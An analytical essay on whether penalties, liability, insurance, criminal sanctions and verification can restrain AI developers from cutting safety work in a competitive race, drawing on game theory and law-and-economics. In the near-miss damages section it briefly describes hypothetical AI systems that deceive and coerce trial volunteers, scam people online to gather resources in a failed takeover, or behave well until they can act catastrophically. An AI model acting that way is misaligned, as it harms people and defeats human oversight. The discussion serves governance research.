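# Whether deterrence and enforcement can restrain competition among AI developers

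## What AI developers compete over and what deterrence means

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the companies charge for access. At the end of 2026, three American firms lead: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with ChatGPT, and Google with Gemini. Meta and SpaceX also train large models but have far fewer customers. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are some months behind the leaders.

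Many people, including some at AI companies, worry that competition leaves too little time and money for making models safe. Governments can respond with fines, liability for harm, criminal punishment or orders to stop. Rival companies can try to exercise restraint together, and states can threaten each other's AI projects. Most of these measures depend on deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose from it. Deterrence is harder when the actor stands to gain more from the act.

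### What a lead is worth

AI developers compete most visibly for customers. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Over that period, Anthropic went from having less than half of OpenAI's revenue to being well ahead, so a lead is worth a great deal but can be lost quickly.

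Revenue then helps a company raise capital, which pays for the computing power behind the next model. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock-market debut and a private placement, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Pejic, who writes on technology and finance, thinks that only Anthropic and Google will remain competitive, because OpenAI loses far more money and will find it harder to raise new capital. His judgment is based more on the companies' finances than on their models, since by his own figures Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing at roughly 50% a quarter. Skilled researchers are scarce too. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down.

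The largest and most speculative prize is a small lead that grows on its own, which might happen if AI models take over the research that produces better models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company puts this feedback loop at the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without the loop. Governments think about the same possibility in military terms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss the belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive field, would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage" large enough to dominate everyone else.

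### Why a developer may cut safety work

Safety work includes testing a model before release, guarding it against theft and filtering dangerous requests. It takes staff and computing power, it can delay a release, and customers sometimes notice it. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new models around the start of September 2026, Anthropic advertised that its safeguards intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned its users that safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it. Anthropic's advertising suggests that buyers see safeguards as a drawback. It doesn't prove that the company cut corners, because fewer interventions can come from more accurate filters as easily as from weaker ones.

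Game theorists call the resulting trap a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it for two actors, chiefly states, that each choose whether to race. Their payoff table also applies to two companies. A higher number means a better outcome for that company, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
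| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. When developers race by cutting safety effort, this is a race to the bottom, in which each rival cuts its effort because the others might. Racing while the other side holds back is called defection, as is breaking an agreement to hold back.

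A calculating company weighs the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that someone imposes it. A fine of 30 that falls on one offender in ten has an expected value of 3. Subtracting 3 from every payoff for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty of 1.5, racing alone yields 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint, but racing against a rival who races yields 0.5, which still beats the 0 from holding back alone. Each company would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so, but not otherwise. In that case verification, meaning outside checks on whether a rival is keeping to a rule or agreement, may do more good than a somewhat larger fine.

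The companies describe their own position in similar terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Until February 2026, the policy included a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic then dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive justified the decision by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had also written that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and check that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe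 harm.

Anthropic's current promises follow the table closely. They apply to models able to replace or greatly speed up top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. It makes no firm promise for the case that creates the dilemma, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases other than the first two. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

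Such statements should be read with caution, because a company that wants to move fast has every reason to describe itself as trapped. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause and that they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause under that pledge. They accept that the collective problem is real, but add that by Anthropic's own logic the company ought to press harder for regulation. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The documents therefore show that developers make future restraint depend on their rivals, but not that rivalry has already made anyone less safe.

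Some evidence suggests that developers would prefer a world in which nobody cut corners. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that might not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect such risks, but racing still wins because being left behind yields 0. If the payoff from mutual racing were −1, a shared race would be worse than being left behind, and the best reply to a racing rival would be to hold back. The best reply to a cautious rival would still be to race, so each developer would try to hold out until the other gave way.

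The table also leaves out everyone who is not a developer. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the public, so even a company with no rivals could spend too little on safety. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

### Whether there is a race

Some scholars think this picture is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), writing mainly about the United States and China, object that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line. Ideas also spread between competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and disclosed little about the method. Knowing that the approach worked was enough to redirect competitors' efforts, and four months later DeepSeek had a model of the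 same kind. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation; Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customers can also switch between models fairly easily. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) adds that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and asks why anyone would give up lasting safety rules for so brief an advantage.

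Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies do not spread to competitors. Stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have given their makers leads of decades, because outsiders cannot match the factories, capital and manufacturing skill they require. AI that improves itself could be another exception. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to keep such a lead from compounding, which is plausible but still a forecast.

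Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case is stronger against governments than against companies. A company that loses customers for a quarter is worse off even if no developer ever gains a decisive advantage. The disagreement is also partly about the word "race". They reserve it for a rush towards a decisive advantage and denied in 2025 that one was under way, though ordinary commercial competition is not in doubt.

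Another objection is that safety can help a company commercially. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, citing among other evidence a 15% rise in funding for financial-technology firms that regulators had admitted to supervised trials. Those trials differ greatly from training a frontier model. A more relevant example is Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, which Williams and Freund welcome as support for a "race to the top". The cost condition limits what the promise can achieve, since the safeguards that competition threatens are presumably the expensive ones.

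If the sceptics are right, enforcement becomes much easier. Leaks reduce the payoff of 4 that a developer earns by racing alone, and they raise the payoff of 0 for the one that holds back, because it can copy what the leader found. With both payoffs at 2.5, holding back is the better choice in every case and the dilemma disappears. Smaller changes would still reduce the penalties needed. A government could also regulate its own developers as it regulates makers of drugs or cars without fearing permanent defeat abroad, as Arbel and Tokson conclude. But if followers reach a dangerous capability a few months after the leader, deterring only the leader delays that capability by only a few months.

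### Forms of deterrence

Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, such as a fine for releasing an untested model. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, and so not worth trying. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, notes that countries have tended to rely on punishment. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates denial with a car owner who fits an alarm and leaves nothing valuable inside, which gives thieves a reason to look elsewhere. For AI, denial might mean allowing customers to buy only licensed models, or controlling the chips that a secret training run would need.

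Punishing one actor may also affect the conduct of others, an effect called general deterrence. For example, fining one developer for hiding an accident may lead another to report its own. Because there are so few frontier developers, each would surely notice a penalty, but they would have few cases from which to judge their own odds of being penalized. Those odds matter because the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research agency of the US Justice Department. The summary is about individuals who commit crimes, and companies with legal departments may weigh certainty and punishment differently.

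### Who restrains whom, and from what

A government can demand documents from a company on its own territory, send inspectors and collect fines through the courts. But it may be unwilling to do so if it believes the company is competing on the nation's behalf. Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

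Companies have much weaker tools for restraining each other. They can publish what they do, and they can match a rival's caution or stop matching it. They cannot inspect or fine one another unless all have agreed to it, and antitrust law, which restricts agreements and conduct that limit competition, may prevent such a pact. Among states, no court can compel a great power. A state can threaten trade measures, sabotage or force, but it has to guess what happens in data centres it cannot enter. When states fail to restrain each other, enforcement at home also weakens, because a government that expects a foreign rival to race is less willing to slow its own developers.

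The target of the restraint matters just as much. Rules can prohibit specific careless acts within the race, such as skipping a test, leaving a model open to theft, or concealing an accident. The speed of the race is harder to restrain because training a better model sooner breaks no law. A legislature or a treaty would first have to create a limit to enforce, for example on computing power. The companies' 2026 statements about slowing down concern speed, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

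Developers could obey every rule about testing and still move too fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it how to make the next one safe. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so slowing development would slow their work too. Either way, a study showing that fines make companies more careful is weak evidence that fines could slow them down.

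A direct test of deterrence would compare similar frontier developers, some facing a credible penalty and others not, and measure how safe their work was afterwards. There are too few developers for that, they react to one another, and the worst harms have not occurred, so the available evidence is indirect. Economists can calculate what penalty would deter a rational company, and mathematical models of AI races add rivals to the calculation, but both rely on assumed payoffs. Laboratory experiments put real people in the developers' dilemma, but for small stakes. Inspections, fines and cartel cases in other industries are numerous enough for statistical study. The histories of carmakers, nuclear operators and chemical companies show large firms under real pressure, but regulators understood those firms' products better than they understand AI. The new AI laws in Europe and the United States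 apply to the right companies but have barely been in force long enough to produce a case. Threats between states are the hardest to judge, because a state that holds back may have been deterred or may never have meant to act.

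## The economics of penalties

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a choice like any other. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. The account describes a company's choice of release date fairly well.

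### How large a penalty must be

Suppose an offence brings a company a gain of g, and the authorities impose a penalty of F with probability p. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, will hold back if

pF > g.

If a developer would gain $500 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and it expects a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter it. Any profit that a court confiscates counts towards that sum.

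This condition gives the penalty needed to stop an act, whether or not the act is worth stopping. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their survey *Law, Public Enforcement of*, instead set the penalty equal to the harm divided by p, a rule they trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If the early release does $1 billion of harm, the penalty should be $4 billion. The expected penalty then equals the harm, and the developer releases early only if it gains more than $1 billion. The rule is designed to allow such releases because it counts the developer's profit as a benefit to society. That is too lenient in a race, because part of the profit comes from customers the developer takes from its rivals, who lose what it gains.

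Suppose the developer has only $3 billion in assets. It cannot pay $4 billion, so its expected penalty is at most $750 million. That is still more than a gain of $500 million, so the developer holds back. But it would go ahead with a release worth $900 million, even though the harm is $1 billion. If the chance of punishment fell from 0.25 to 0.15, it would expect to lose only $450 million and would go ahead even for the original $500 million.

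Since only the product of p and F matters here, a one-in-ten chance of a $5 billion fine deters as well as a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion fine. Inspectors cost money and fines do not, so Becker's reasoning implies setting the largest possible fine and hiring few inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons not to go that far. People think it unfair to ruin a company over a minor breach. Fining every offence the maximum also removes the reason to prefer a small offence to a large one. If the fine is the same for a late report as for a hidden accident, a developer that has already missed the deadline may as well hide the accident.

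Court mistakes raise the penalty needed for deterrence. If courts wrongly clear a fraction a of the guilty companies that come before them and wrongly punish a fraction b of the innocent ones, the condition becomes (1 − a − b)pF > g. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the penalty needed in the example rises from $2 billion to about $2.9 billion. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because obeying the rule then gives less protection. Such mistakes seem likely with AI, since experts have not settled how much testing is enough.

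Reducing the fine for developers that confess hardly weakens deterrence. A developer that has broken the rule and faces a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion fine expects to lose $500 million on average. It will confess if the fine for confessing is slightly below $500 million. The regulator then learns of the problem while there may still be time to limit the harm.

### Companies that cannot pay

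Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when a person or company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the full harm it may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than it has. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

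In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, q(x). If an accident does damage L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + q(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets y, smaller than L, minimizes x + q(x)y instead. Suppose a $100 million safety programme would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The programme is worth the money for society because it prevents $500 million of expected damage. But it saves a developer with $5 billion in assets only $50 million, so the developer skips it. Shavell also found that companies with few enough assets take no care at all.

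The type of liability affects how much care a company takes. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than proper care. Shavell concluded that negligence gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees them from liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* limits this result to cases where care takes effort. When care costs money, companies take more of it under strict liability. Testing a frontier model mostly costs money, so Shavell's ranking may not hold for AI.

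A company that has raised as much money as Anthropic could pay a $4 billion fine, but it might not be able to pay for the harm caused by a large accident. In AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil said that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the benefits of a rule, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths.

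A government can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile. A chemical plant that might do $2 million of damage, but whose expected damage is $100,000, should operate if its owner would willingly pay $100,000, even if the owner doesn't have $2 million. Compulsory insurance leads a company to take proper care if the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't see this, the company may take less care than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for the damage. The effect of compulsory insurance on AI developers' care therefore depends on whether insurers can judge the safety of an AI model, which developers themselves find hard.

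Some harms would also leave no court able to punish anyone. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, thinks it plausible that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that would bankrupt the company, destroy the legal system or kill everyone. The people who run the company would suffer in such a disaster too, but Weil points out that this does little to deter them. A company would find an even chance of earning $100 billion attractive even if it came with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, which is a terrible bet for humanity.

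### Late penalties and enormous prizes

The basic condition leaves out time. A developer collects the gain from an early release within months, but an investigation, trial and appeals can take years. If the developer discounts future money at 20% a year, a $2 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to about $800 million today. The fine would have to be about $5 billion to deter as much as $2 billion paid immediately. Charging interest on the fine offsets the delay only to the extent that the rate matches the return the company earns on its money. Companies can also negotiate a settlement during the wait. Polinsky and Shavell note that settlements dilute deterrence, since a company settles only if that leaves it better off than a trial.

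The chance of a very large prize makes deterrence harder. Suppose the early release also brings a 1% chance of a lead worth $1 trillion. That adds $10 billion to the expected gain and raises the necessary penalty from $2 billion to $42 billion, which is more than current AI laws allow. Raising the probability of punishment to 0.9 would bring the necessary penalty below $12 billion, so better detection helps more than threatening a larger penalty that nobody can impose. No fine is large enough if the prize includes power over the government that would collect it.

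An order to stop works differently, because it takes away the gain itself. Polinsky and Shavell use "incapacitation" for sanctions that remove an actor's ability to do harm, such as a prison term or the loss of the right to operate in a market. Incapacitation does not depend on how the company weighs the gain against the penalty. But an order to withdraw a model has to come before the developer has benefited from its lead, and a regulator can act that fast only if it already knows what the developer is doing.

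### Liability after harm, or rules before it

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, while regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Administrative costs also affect the choice. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct rules. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows formally that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best.

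Frontier AI developers clearly know more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability, but the size of the possible harm favours rules. Weil expects victims to be able to trace many injuries to a particular system, so developers would escape suit less often than polluters do, though he accepts that election interference and misinformation would rarely lead to a successful claim. The administrative costs of rules could be low, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could watch all of them with a modest staff, if it could hire the right people.

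Rules also allow smaller penalties. Suppose an untested release has a 1% chance of doing $40 billion of damage. A government that waits for the damage must threaten a $40 billion penalty, which many companies could not pay. If it punishes the untested release itself, it needs to charge only the expected damage of $400 million, or $800 million if it catches half of such releases. Polinsky and Shavell give the similar example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which an inspector can check without waiting for a spill. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the expected damage. This is harder than measuring the damage after a spill, because people disagree fiercely about how dangerous an untested model is.

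Rules also leave companies free to do too much of a dangerous activity. A driver who obeys every traffic law pays nothing for the risk that each extra mile adds. Similarly, a developer that runs every required test pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has no reason to consider whether to train the model. Strict liability would make it pay for that risk, up to the limit of its assets.

In 2024, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries, should mostly fill gaps until proper AI regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He sees the core problem as developers and their customers gaining from frontier AI while other people bear most of the risk, and his main argument is that liability addresses this directly. In the AXRP interview he added that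 neither the government nor the developers yet know which steps make an advanced system safe, and that liability makes the companies, which have most of the expertise, responsible for finding out. He would accept safety rules as long as the statute states that obeying them does not protect a company from lawsuits.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because courts make errors, the fear of lawsuits discourages useful activity, so obeying a safety standard should sometimes exempt a company from liability entirely. Their argument applies when an activity is worth more to society than to the company. It has little force for people who worry about an AI race, because they believe frontier development is worth more to the company than to society. *Litigating Catastrophe* warns that lawsuits against those who are trying to reduce a catastrophic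 risk may make it worse, though lawsuits against those who create the risk can reduce it if no regulatory scheme covers it.

Weil, who once campaigned for a carbon tax, thinks a similar tax on AI risk would not work. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but one AI model may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. He told AXRP that a regulator able to measure the danger well enough to tax it could simply decide which models to allow.

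### Reaching the person who decides

Fines fall on the company rather than on the people who decide when to release its models. An executive might earn a $20 million bonus by releasing a model this quarter. If the company is fined $2 billion five years later, the shareholders bear the loss, and the executive may have left by then. A founder who owns much of the company would lose more from the fine, but only in proportion to their shares.

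Polinsky and Shavell explain that, in the simplest theory, it does not matter whether the government fines a company or its employee, because the two can divide any fine between them by contract. A company that expects a heavy fine will write contracts that make its staff careful. The theory fails when the employee cannot pay. No executive can repay $2 billion out of salary, so the company cannot threaten a financial penalty in proportion to the damage. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that prison for individuals may then be worthwhile even if the company could pay the whole fine.

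A company cannot reimburse an executive for a prison term, as it can for a fine. The term may not have to be long. The first years are probably the worst, because of the shock and the stigma, so a one-in-five chance of two years may deter more than a one-in-ten chance of four. Prison is costly to society, however, and a mistaken conviction does more damage than a mistaken fine. Polinsky and Shavell therefore prefer to reserve prison for people who were at fault, but to establish fault a court has to know what a careful person would have done. A legislature can make that question easier by giving named executives specific duties. It might require one of them to certify before each release that the company has run certain tests, and make it a crime to sign a certificate knowing it is false. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the certificate was false and that the executive knew it,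 but not that the release was unreasonable. Executives might respond by learning as little as possible about what they sign, unless the law also requires them to check that it is true.

Personal penalties such as prison could also deter a company whose prize is far larger than any fine, because a prison sentence is as serious for its chief executive as for the head of a small firm. But the executive's own share of the prize would also be huge, and someone who sincerely believes that a careless rival will otherwise win may accept the risk.

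### Damages for near misses

Weil's proposal is an attempt to punish the risk of a catastrophe before the catastrophe happens. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an AI system that is running a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer could not have been sure beforehand that a system willing to do this would fail in so limited a way, and Weil wants it to pay for the larger disaster that it risked. He would do this through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Each victim's share, S, would be

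S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it at the time of release. CP is the harm to this victim, and CT is the harm to all victims who can sue. Suppose the release carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, N is $1 billion. If the trial did $50 million of harm, $1 million of it to one patient, that patient would receive 2% of N, or $20 million. The final ratio compares how much precautions against this patient's injury would have helped prevent the catastrophe with how much precautions against the average injury would have. If they would have helped half as much, the award falls to $10 million.

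A developer that prevents some small injuries without reducing the larger danger would still owe the same total punitive damages. But if it prevents every small injury, nobody can sue and it owes nothing. The formula could therefore reward a developer for eliminating the small injuries while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil recognizes this risk and relies on the relevance ratio to limit it.

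Besides punitive damages, Weil would apply strict liability to developers, as American law does to people who use dynamite. His reason is that a victim who sues for negligence must name a reasonable precaution that the developer omitted, and not building the system does not count as one. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. He was still advocating all three measures in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

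Much depends on N, and experts' estimates of it differ by many orders of magnitude. Weil suggests adding up the risks from specific routes to disaster, using tests to estimate whether the model could follow each route and whether it would. Juries would choose among the resulting estimates. He told AXRP that he could accept erratic juries as long as they did not lean consistently one way, because developers respond to the average award they expect. He added that a regulator needs even more knowledge, because it must know what to do about the danger as well as how large it is.

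A high estimate of the risk can make the award too large to collect, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance has an expected cost of $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit when the chance of disaster is very high. For the most dangerous systems, then, deterrence has to come mainly from the insurance requirement, which would also bring in an insurer more cautious than a developer who dismisses the danger. But if the required cover exceeds what insurers will sell, the requirement amounts to a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban could enact one directly.

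The most damaging objection is that there may be no near misses, because a highly capable system might behave well until it can do something catastrophic. Weil replies that the scheme needs few actual cases, or even none, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident first. One of his examples is a failed takeover attempt, in which a system scams people online to build up resources and harms some of them before anyone shuts it down. Another is a system with goals so narrow that it has no reason to avoid being caught. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that the scheme does not work where such accidents are unlikely.

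American courts are also unlikely to adopt the plan on their own. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, they have no precedent for charging a defendant for harm that did not occur, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago for tying punitive damages to the chance of escaping liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. Weil told AXRP that he did not expect to persuade them either and that legislation was more promising. A statute could announce the liability in advance, whereas a court must wait for a case, and AI might advance too quickly for the first cases to finish in time.

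### Informed companies without rivals

All of these calculations depend on the company's own beliefs. Polinsky and Shavell stress that people respond to the penalty they perceive, and that the actual penalty matters only as far as they learn about it. Frontier developers have few past cases to learn from. Beliefs about harm matter as much as beliefs about punishment. Suppose a developer faces $40 billion of liability for an accident whose true probability is 1%. If the developer puts the probability at 1 in 10,000, it treats an expected cost of $400 million as $4 million. Overconfidence therefore weakens liability almost as much as bankruptcy does. A penalty for skipping a test is less vulnerable to this error, because the developer knows whether it ran the test. Statistical studies of other industries can show whether fines change companies' conduct, but they cannot correct a developer's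 estimate of a danger that nobody has yet observed.

The basic theory leaves out rivals and takes the gain of $500 million as given, although the gain depends on what competitors do. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer that waits may lose $300 million from its existing customers. Going ahead is then worth $800 million, and the necessary penalty rises from $2 billion to $3.2 billion.

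A developer can also endanger the public by publishing details that help slower companies catch up, because the leaders may then hurry and take less care. Weil sees no fair or workable way to hold the developer liable for what the leaders do. A strong liability law in one country does not bind every developer. Companies may move their work abroad, and victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries' courts would enforce each other's judgments. He has no similar remedy for a government that builds AI itself, since governments are often immune from lawsuits and officials care more about political consequences than about damages.

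## Mathematical models of AI races with sanctions

In mathematical models of AI races, each developer's best level of care depends on how careful its rivals are, and the model shows what levels of care the developers settle on. Some of these models include sanctions, while others only show the incentives that a sanction would have to overcome.

### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and it chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's working AI at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. When µ is high, capability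 affects who wins more than choosing a lower safety level does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which costs ε/n because the team wins one time in n. The two effects balance at

s = µ / (en),

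or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity between the five brings it down to 20%.

In Armstrong's model, better information raises the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team gambles on low safety because it can hardly win otherwise, and the risk with two teams rises from zero to 33%. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever a rival is close behind, and the risk is 42%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that such knowledge can raise or lower the risk, since rivals may learn that they are close or that they are far apart. These results don't count against verification, because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each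 other, so they have no agreement for inspectors to protect.

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters greatly, because a large field makes a weak, reckless team unlikely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) presents a model consistent with the general pattern, in which splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

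Armstrong's model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If every team had to pay f for each unit of missing safety, whether or not it won, the equilibrium safety level would be s = µ(1/n + f)/e. Five teams would then take full precautions once f reached 0.3, or 30% of the value of a working AI. If that value were $1 trillion, a team that took no precautions would face an expected penalty of $300 billion.

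### One round of a longer race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled the race as W rounds, in each of which a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s (from here on, s stands for speed, not safety). Two developers share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. With probability p, an UNSAFE developer is exposed and earns nothing in that round, and a rival that escapes exposure takes the whole market. The table gives the payoff to the developer in the left-hand column.

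| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p)·b/(s + 1) + p·b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p)·sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p²)·b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly use the values b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If unsafe play is at first assumed never to be exposed, two SAFE developers earn 1 each. A developer that plays UNSAFE against a SAFE rival earns 1.5 × 4 / 2.5 = 2.4, and the rival earns 0.6. Two UNSAFE developers earn 2 each, because they split the same market without paying for safety. Within a single round, then, both developers earn more by playing UNSAFE.

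Exposure changes this. Against a SAFE rival, UNSAFE play earns 2.4(1 − p) on average, which falls below 1 only when p is greater than about 0.58. Against an UNSAFE rival the threshold is lower, about 0.43, because a SAFE developer takes the whole market when its rival is exposed. Both thresholds are high because exposure takes away only the round's revenue. Adding a fine of 4.6 would lower the threshold against a SAFE rival from 0.58 to 0.2.

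### The prize and the risk of disaster

The developer that finishes the race first also wins a prize, B, which the two developers share if they finish together. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. This probability is r/2 for a developer that plays UNSAFE half the time.

With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize dwarfs the market. Average payoffs per round, without exposure, are now as follows.

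| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 51 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | 152.4 × (1 − r) | 77 × (1 − r) |

A lone UNSAFE developer earns 152.4, of which 150 comes from the prize. Even if it were certain to be found out, it would lose only the other 2.4, so detection hardly affects a short race. To have much effect, a sanction has to make the developer less likely to win the prize by slowing it down or stopping it, as the orders discussed in the previous section do.

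In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter, and developers' behaviour depends mainly on the chance that unsafe play is detected. With a race length of W = 1,000,000 and a detection probability of p = 0.5, SAFE play takes over at any level of disaster risk r, even though developers would all earn more by playing UNSAFE when r is below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator has to know roughly how near the prize is before choosing a policy.

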